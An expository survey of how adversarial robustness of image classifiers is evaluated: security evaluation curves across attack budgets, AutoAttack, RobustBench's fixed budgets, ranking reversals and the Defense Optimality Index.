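The advice to test at increasing attack strengths began in computer security. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) compared eight spam filters, one for each combination of two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The budget was the maximum number of words the attacker could insert or disguise in each spam message.

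Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. As the budget grew, their scores fell at very different rates, and all reached zero between 30 and 50 changed words. A logistic regression filter with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every budget. These curves are more trustworthy than most later ones for images because the filters added up word weights, so the attacker could find the best possible changes by starting with the words that had the largest weights.

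Another of their tests produced curves that cross. The attacker supplied part of the training data for a network intrusion detector, and the budget was the attacker's share of that data. One setting of the detector was slightly better than another with no attack, but worse when the attacker controlled only about 1% of the data.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues applied the same framework to detectors of malicious PDF files. They plotted the share of malicious files that evaded detection against the number of keywords the attacker could add, from 0 to 50. Linear detectors nearly always failed after 5 to 10 additions.

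*Wild Patterns*, a 2017 survey by Biggio and Roli, called these plots security evaluation curves. One of its examples was a robot's vision system with a defense that rejected images unlike its training data. The curve showed that the defense helped only against small perturbations and lowered accuracy somewhat when there was no attack.

Biggio and Roli also argued that an evaluation should not rely on minimally changed images, because a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. If the attacker knows the exact classifier, this doesn't change the ideal curve, because a change within ε can fool the classifier exactly when the smallest change that fools it is at most ε. Using the whole budget matters when the attacker has to prepare images on a different network, as the contestants in the MNIST challenge did at first, because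 an image that barely fools one network often fails to fool another.

*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses the same method, with the stated purpose of showing when a defense fails rather than which attacks it withstands. Every defense fails against a large enough perturbation, so the useful comparison is whether a new defense fails at a larger one than its competitors do.

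### The checks in the 2019 guide

Carlini and colleagues discussed the curve in their guide's list of common severe flaws, which could invalidate a robustness claim entirely. They valued the curve partly as a test of the attack, and readers can make several of their checks by looking at its shape.

The guide requires the attack's success rate to increase strictly with ε, which is slightly too strong for a small test set. The imaginary classifier's accuracy stays at 60% between 3/255 and 5/255 because no image has a distance in between. Flat accuracy can therefore occur even when nothing is wrong, but accuracy that goes back up as ε grows suggests a faulty attack or, as may have happened with Sabre, a defense that changed between measurements.

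Accuracy must also fall to the level of guessing when the distortion is high, which in L∞ means by 0.5 at the latest.

The guide also recommends extending the horizontal axis until the attack always succeeds, since an attack that still fails at very large budgets is not working properly. The one exception is a classifier that ignores its input, such as the network Sharma and Chen retrained at 0.4, which labeled every digit a 1. Its true curve is a horizontal line above zero.

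An evaluation can pass such checks and still be badly wrong, as happened with Pang and colleagues' ensemble. Carlini and colleagues warned that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy everything on their list.

### When the ranking depends on the budget

The guide used the curve mainly to catch errors. Risse and colleagues argued that the curve is needed even when every measurement is perfect, because the classifier that is more robust at one budget may be less robust at another. They proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second.

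Their construction puts the data on a line. Suppose each "image" is a single number, and that the correct label is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. Classifier A switches from 0 to 1 at −4 and classifier B switches at +4. Four images have label 0, two at −5.5 and two at −7.5. Six have label 1, one at 4.5, two at 6.5 and three at 20. Both classifiers label all ten correctly. For budgets up to 4, an attacker can fool A only on the negative numbers, which lie near its switching point, and B only on the positive ones. The first images to fail are therefore B's at a distance of 0.5, then A's at 1.5, B's at 2.5 and A's at 3.5:

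| Budget | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% |

The lead changes hands at every budget, and adding more images in the same pattern would make it change as often as desired.

The theorem shows only that such reversals are possible. To find out whether they occur in practice, Risse and colleagues attacked published CIFAR-10 networks that shared one small design but had different training. These are the robust accuracies, converted from the errors they reported:

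| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin training with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Margin training pushes the network's decision boundaries away from the training images. Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255. It is last there by only one point, a difference that a slightly better attack could reverse. The 19-point gap between it and training on a provable bound is much harder to dismiss, as is the fact that these two methods are in the opposite order at 1/255. Researchers commonly use all three budgets on CIFAR-10, so a paper could use any of them without attracting attention.

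Dong and colleagues had found a similar reversal in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, where they used curves as their main measure for 16 defenses and 15 attacks. They compared adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that also penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. TRADES was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The usual summaries did not show this reversal, because TRADES scored better on both of them. Under the BIM attack, it had higher accuracy at 8/255 (56.8% to 48.3%) and a larger median distance (0.037 to 0.030). Dong and colleagues "strongly advise" researchers to present results mainly as curves.

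They also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries, and considered a defense that fails after 100 steps more resistant than one that fails after 10. That difference offers little security, since few attackers would have to stop at 10 steps. The plot is more useful for checking the attack. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, as it was when ALP's inventors tested it with only a few steps, the attack has not converged.

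A curve can also show that a network was fitted to one budget. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, describe a "robustness cliff", a sharp loss of robustness just beyond the budget used in training. The MNIST challenge model's drop just beyond 0.3 is a clear example, and a test at 0.3 alone would not have shown it. Wong and colleagues tried to avoid the cliff by training without a single target budget. For each image, they began with a small budget and multiplied it by a fixed factor until the attack succeeded or reached an upper limit. Risse and colleagues saw milder bends at about 0.1 in the curves of two networks trained for that budget, one on MNIST and one on pictures of clothing. They thought these might be signs of the same overfitting.

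One curve covers only one norm. In L2, the distance from an image to the boundary of a linear classifier is its score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. In L∞, it is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose an image scores 7 on one classifier with weights (3, 4) and on another with weights (5, 0). Both weight vectors have length 5, so both L2 distances are 1.4. In L∞, the distance is 1.0 for the first classifier and 1.4 for the second, which makes the second more robust. Risse and colleagues found that two of their CIFAR-10 networks ranked one way at an L∞ budget of 2/255 and the other way at an L2 budget of 0.1.

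Few papers gave readers enough information to notice any of this. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single budget, five at a few budgets, and five across a wide range. Three of the last five analyzed randomized smoothing, which yields a radius for each image anyway. The count is approximate, since it includes the local linearization paper of Qin and colleagues among the twelve, although that paper gave ImageNet results at both 4/255 and 16/255.

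### A weak attack raises the whole curve

An attack that works poorly against a defense usually does so at every budget, so plotting accuracy at more budgets doesn't reveal that the attack is weak. Similarly, Scionis and colleagues point out that a single figure showing high accuracy under attack could mean either a strong defense or a weak attack.

*DRIFT* (2025), for example, tests a defense that filters images and reports 76% accuracy under PGD at 2/255, 68% at 8/255 and 59% at 20/255. Accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, as it should, but the attacker in this test did not know about the defense. The paper describes the figures as an upper bound and reports adaptive attacks separately. The budgets also stop at 20/255, long before accuracy approaches zero.

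The measurements of Dong and colleagues show how much the choice of attack can matter for a single network. The diverse ensemble in this table is the method of Pang and colleagues. The random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network, and NES is an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs:

| CIFAR-10 network | Attack | Median L∞ distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
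| Adversarial training | FGSM | 0.039 | 56.0% |
| Adversarial training | BIM | 0.030 | 48.3% |
| Diverse ensemble | FGSM | 0.037 | 56.0% |
| Diverse ensemble | BIM | 0.008 | 12.2% |
| Random self-ensemble | NES | 0.293 | 79.7% |
| Random self-ensemble | BIM | 0.018 | 23.5% |

The diverse ensemble appears as robust as adversarial training under the single-step FGSM attack, but under the stronger BIM its median distance is about a quarter of adversarial training's. Even BIM overestimated its robustness, since Tramèr and colleagues later measured 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings for all defenses, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tuned theirs to the ensemble.

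The random self-ensemble's result under NES is suspicious even without further tests. It implies that half of the images withstand changes of 0.293, but the two closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are only 0.27 apart. Dong and colleagues attributed the failure of NES to the network's random outputs, which make the estimated gradients useless.

The earliest curves already had this problem. In the 2013 tests on PDF files, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack stops almost at once. They added a term to the attack that pulled each malicious file toward the features of legitimate ones, and many more files got past the networks.

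Weak attacks can also create or hide a crossing between two curves. If one defense obstructs the attack more than the other does, its curve is inflated more, and the crossing moves or disappears. The comparison is sound only if the attack is about equally close to the best possible attack on both defenses.

### Which budgets count

Even an exact curve of accuracy against budget leaves open which budgets matter. TRADES does worse than adversarial training at a budget of 0.15, or about 38/255. That is more than four times the customary budget, and large enough to make the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels identical. Most readers would therefore have good reason to choose TRADES, even though the ranking reverses at that budget.

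Using the area under the curve avoids choosing a single budget, but it gives accuracy at very large budgets the same weight as accuracy at very small ones. Scionis and colleagues stop measuring the area at the budget where their strongest combination of attacks reduces accuracy to 0%. This limits the range, but it can still include budgets that make images unrecognizable.

Work on randomized smoothing often uses a similar summary, the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as 0 and equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticizes this metric, and simple arithmetic supports the criticism. If ten images all have a radius of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and certified accuracy at that radius is 100%. If two images have a radius of 2.5 and the other eight are misclassified,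 the average is still 0.5, but certified accuracy at 0.5 is 20%.

The formula for the radius makes such imbalances likely. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.76σ to its radius, while raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 on a difficult image adds only 0.25σ, even though the second change moves the image from undecided to correct. A training method can therefore raise the average by increasing p further on images the classifier already handles well, and only the curve shows that the difficult images have not improved.

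Risse and colleagues judge which budgets are reasonable by how far apart a dataset's images of different classes are. In a dataset of German traffic signs, the two most similar images of different signs are only 0.07 apart in L∞, or about 18/255, compared with 0.88 for MNIST digits. A budget of 0.3 that seems reasonable for the digits is therefore impossible for the signs. Risse and colleagues recommend that authors publish the full curve and use distances like these to justify any budget they single out.

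## One fixed budget or a whole curve: benchmark practice since 2020

Risse and colleagues advised publishing whole curves in 2020, but the advice has had limited effect. That same year, another group launched RobustBench, which ranks classifiers by robust accuracy at a single budget and became the usual place to compare defenses. Its fixed budgets ended most arguments about ε for the classifiers it accepts. However, rankings at one budget don't show how the order changes at others, although many of the clearest changes involve networks trained for different budgets or norms.

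### AutoAttack

A shared budget is of little use if some researchers use strong attacks within it and others use weak ones. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

Ordinary PGD depends heavily on its step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at scheduled points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising. It then continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

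The usual loss, cross-entropy, causes a separate problem. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large number can make it this certain without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that ignores such scaling:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

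Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 9, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(9 − 4)/(9 − 1) = −0.625. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives the same result.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, then a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and finally Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs. It counts as successful on an image if any of the four attacks fools the network. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. For all but one, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten points lower. The exception was the local linearization network of Qin and colleagues, whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than reported.

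AutoAttack works at any budget, and Croce and Hein did not impose a single one. According to the notes published with their code, also titled *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, each CIFAR-10 network in the L∞ list was tested at the budget set in its original paper. Croce and Hein tested a randomized classifier by Grathwohl and others (2020) at two budgets. Its accuracy fell from the reported 47.6% to 9.9% at 8/255, and from 72.6% to 48.0% at 4/255. The original tests had overestimated its robustness at both budgets, so reporting the second one had not revealed that the attack was weak.

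### One budget per leaderboard

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build a public ranking of defenses. They set the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, and the L2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They took these values from earlier work and explained that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget. The small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that this is only roughly true at 8/255.

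ImageNet networks accept images of different sizes, and RobustBench applies the same L∞ budget, 4/255, to all of them. This works because an L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately. An L2 budget would be harder to apply across image sizes. If one network's images have four times as many pixels as another's, the same L2 budget spread evenly allows only half as large a change to each value.

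The main benefit of a fixed budget is that results from different years can be compared. At a budget of 8/255, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026 listed robust accuracies of 44.04% for the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues, 66.56% for the best network of March 2021, and 73.71% for the leading network, from 2024. A defender cannot raise a network's score by choosing a smaller budget, such as 0.01, nor can a critic lower it by attacking with a larger one, such as 0.07.

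Using one fixed budget also saves computing time. According to Croce and colleagues, testing one large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor, so repeating the test at ten budgets could take several days. The results are also very stable, with a standard deviation of at most 0.018 points when they repeated the test with four random seeds on each of four networks.

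RobustBench is this reliable partly because it excludes defenses that are hard to test. A classifier must have usable gradients, always give the same answer for the same input, and not run an optimization procedure on each input. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses that break these rules often obstruct standard attacks without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack handles all of them well. The rules exclude several defenses whose budgets or tests caused disputes, including feature squeezing and the later versions of Sabre, which round pixel values, and VOneNet, which adds random noise. For such defenses, researchers still have to agree on a budget and design an attack case by case.

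### From the size of the change to the strength of the attack

With the budget fixed, the remaining disagreements on the leaderboard are mostly about whether AutoAttack was strong enough. RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result beside the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. Two entries show why it needs both:

| Network | AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading network of 2024 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
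| Same network with MeanSparse added | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Best network of March 2021 | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Same network with a neural differential equation added | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse, which filters a network's internal signals, and another addition to a different network both seemed to help under AutoAttack, but stronger attacks showed that each modified network was less robust than the one it was built on. The attack on MeanSparse used BPDA, the gradient approximation of Athalye and colleagues. For the other network, the attackers reused images they had made to fool the original.

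Croce and colleagues also added an automatic warning that the gradients may be misleading. It appears if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. They introduced this check after testing a version of k-Winners-Take-All, whose accuracy fell from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% when they gave Square Attack 30 random starts.

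### Networks tested at 0.031

Some leaderboard entries still use budgets that defenders chose. In the April 2026 version, RobustBench marks seven of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries as using 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. At least one CIFAR-100 network has the same note.

The effect on accuracy is small but can exceed the gap between neighboring entries. The network in 35th place, from a method called geometry-aware adversarial training, fell from 89.36% on clean images to 59.64% at 0.031. That is an average loss of about 3.8 points per step of 1/255, so raising the budget by the remaining tenth of a step to 8/255 would lower its accuracy by roughly another 0.4 points. The next network, tested at the full 8/255, is 0.11 points behind, so their order would probably reverse if both were tested at the same budget. TRADES, in 67th place, has a similar advantage over the local linearization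 network, which is two places lower and 0.24 points behind.

These differences are far too small to show that either method is better. The mismatch matters mainly because a ranking places one method above the other even when they differ by only 0.11 points.

### A reversal that better attacks cannot remove

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard also proves that some curves cross. One network, trained with bilateral adversarial training, has 92.80% clean accuracy and at most 29.35% accuracy at 8/255. Another has only 44.73% clean accuracy but is mathematically proven to keep at least 32.24% at 8/255. The second is therefore more accurate at 8/255, and no stronger attack could reverse that order.

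A user who expected only tiny perturbations would choose the first network, but the leaderboard ranks it one place below the second. Readers can infer this reversal from the clean accuracy in the next column, but the leaderboard has no such clue when two networks have similar clean accuracy or their curves cross beyond 8/255.

### How far rankings move

Scionis and colleagues measured how much robustness rankings depend on the budget. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 networks and ten ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset. With L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places over the range of budgets. With L∞ perturbations on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

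The CIFAR-10 result exaggerates how serious the problem is for an ordinary leaderboard. Researchers had trained only four of the 20 networks specifically for L2, and most of the others for L∞. Networks trained for different norms are likely to have curves of different shapes, and RobustBench is meant to compare networks under the kind of change they were trained to resist. Many scores were also close together. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, five networks had between 64.2% and 65.8% accuracy, so one of them could move several places if its accuracy changed by a point or two relative to the others.

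On ImageNet, a mismatch of norms cannot explain the changes in rank, because all ten networks had been trained for L∞. But at 4/255 the best three were within 0.9 percentage points of each other, or nine images out of 1,000, so the number of places a network moves is a poor measure of how much its robustness differs from that of the others.

Scionis and colleagues also looked for pairs of networks whose ranking reverses beyond the standard budget. In L2, they show a network that Maini and others trained for three norms at once and another that Wang and others trained for L∞. Wang's network leads by 71% to 59% at a budget of 0.5, but Maini's overtakes it at larger budgets. In L∞, they report only one such pair, on ImageNet.

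Their results suggest that there are more cases in which the ranking of two networks depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10, a network by Gowal and others is slightly less accurate at 8/255 than one by Cui and others (66.7% versus 67.9%), but has a larger area under its curve. It must therefore be more accurate at some other budget, most likely a larger one.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose to replace the single budget with a score for the whole curve. For each image, they find the network that withstands the largest change and record that distance. The curve made from these best distances is the defense frontier, and no real network need achieve it. A network's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier:

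$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{area under the curve of } f}{\text{area under the defense frontier}}$$

Because the area under a curve equals the mean fooling distance, the index is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose two classifiers have these distances on four images, in steps of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 8 |
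| Classifier B | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Frontier | 5 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 9 |

A scores 8/9, or 89%, and B scores 7/9, or 78%. But at a budget of 4/255, B still classifies all four images correctly while A fails on one. B is the better choice for a user concerned only with changes of that size, although its index is lower.

The range of budgets also affects the ranking. If changes above 8/255 are too large to be of interest, every longer distance should count as 8. A's mean then falls to 6, while B's stays at 7 and the frontier's becomes 7. B scores 100% and A 86%, so the order reverses. Scionis and colleagues instead extend the range until the frontier reaches zero, which happens at the distance of the most resistant image for any network.

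The frontier also doesn't affect the ranking. Every network's area is divided by the same number, so ranking by the index is the same as ranking by mean fooling distance. Adding a new network can raise the frontier and lower every other network's score, but it can't change which of two existing networks is ahead. Because the ranking depends only on a mean, the index has all the weaknesses of an average.

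A network's rank can change considerably depending on whether it is judged by the index or at a single budget. In L2 on CIFAR-10, a network that Jiang and others trained for L1 ranks third of 20 by the index, with 73.9%, but 14th at the standard budget of 0.5, with 62.2% accuracy. Wang's network is fourth at 0.5 and eighth by the index. On ImageNet in L∞, the network with the highest accuracy at 4/255, where it leads by only 0.1 points, is fourth by the index.

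For L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, the index and accuracy at 8/255 give nearly the same ranking. The same five networks lead both lists, though in a different order, and the other 15 keep their places apart from ties. For the best-known leaderboard, the customary budget is a fairly good guide to the average over all budgets, at least among these networks.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area under the curve does not show whether a network is more robust to small changes or to large ones. They advise anyone choosing between two defenses to consider which part of the curve matters for the intended use. This requires the full curve, which they publish for all 30 networks.

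### What a whole curve costs

The computation needed to draw a full curve is a weaker objection than it was in 2020. Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks and counted each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. Their most thorough combination used up to 12,000 queries per image to estimate the entire curve. For the most robust network they tested, AutoAttack used about 6,700 queries per image at a single L∞ budget, so the full curve took less than twice as many. The difference is much larger for weak networks. AutoAttack needed only about 200 queries per image for some of them, because it stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds.

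The new attacks are stronger than AutoAttack in L2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy at an L2 budget of 3, while the 12,000-query combination left 15.5%. In L∞, the comparison depends on the measure. At the standard budgets, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 13 of the 30 networks, although the differences were mostly small. Over whole curves, it did at least as well on 10 of the 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues had not used to choose the attacks. Unlike AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, the combination has no attack that works without gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot fairly test defenses that hide their gradients.

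They suggest starting with a 4,000-query test to save effort. If a new defense's curve already lies below the 12,000-query curve of an established one, they reject the new defense, since further attacks could only lower its curve. This is reasonable for screening, but it does not prove that the established defense is more robust, since a stronger attack might lower the established defense's curve too.

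### A benchmark built on curves

One large benchmark did adopt curves. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARES-Bench, which covers 55 ImageNet networks. The study plotted accuracy against ε for 1,000 images, using the same binary search that Dong and colleagues had used.

Liu and colleagues gave a practical reason for preferring curves. In 2021, Tang and others found that transformers, a newer type of network, are more robust than convolutional networks, the older standard design, while Mahmood and others found no advantage. Liu and colleagues attributed the conflict to the different budgets in the two studies.

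Their own results suggest that the choice of networks could also have produced it. At the same budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained transformer, ViT-B, kept 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.7% for ResNet-152, an older convolutional network, and 56.8% for ConvNeXt-B, a modern one about the size of ViT-B. A researcher could therefore find the transformer more or less robust than a convolutional network at the same ε, depending on which convolutional network they chose.

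The clearest reversal in ARES-Bench involves the feature denoising network that Xie and colleagues had trained at 16/255. At 4/255 it kept 41.0% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for a network of similar design that Liu and colleagues had trained at 4/255, but by 8/255 the denoising network was ahead. The ranking of the two networks on a leaderboard with one fixed budget therefore depends on whether that budget is 4/255 or 8/255.

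The networks that Liu and colleagues trained adversarially ranked in much the same order across budgets, and changes to the training recipe produced nearly parallel curves. A single budget is probably enough to compare such recipes, but relying on one is risky when the networks were trained for different budgets, as with feature denoising, or for different norms.

Liu and colleagues had the curves available but still used 4/255 for their main tables of adversarial robustness and for their headline result, 62.3% accuracy for the large transformer Swin-L. A single number is easier to quote, and 4/255 allowed a direct comparison with RobustBench.

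### Recent papers and automated attacks

Single budgets also remain common in papers on new methods. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most of its results, and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses it for its adaptive attack. *DRIFT* (2025) reports results across budgets, but only for an attacker unaware of the defense. The adaptive attacks would also have to be run at several budgets to show how quickly the defense fails against an informed attacker.

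The AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) attacked Sabre at the customary budgets. Its inventors had claimed robustness at those budgets, so a successful attack counted against their claim. Applying the same budgets to every defense would simplify automated scoring, but some inventors claimed robustness only at smaller ones. For example, an agent that fooled the ensemble of Pang and colleagues at 8/255 (about 0.031) would not have disproved their claim of robustness at 0.01.
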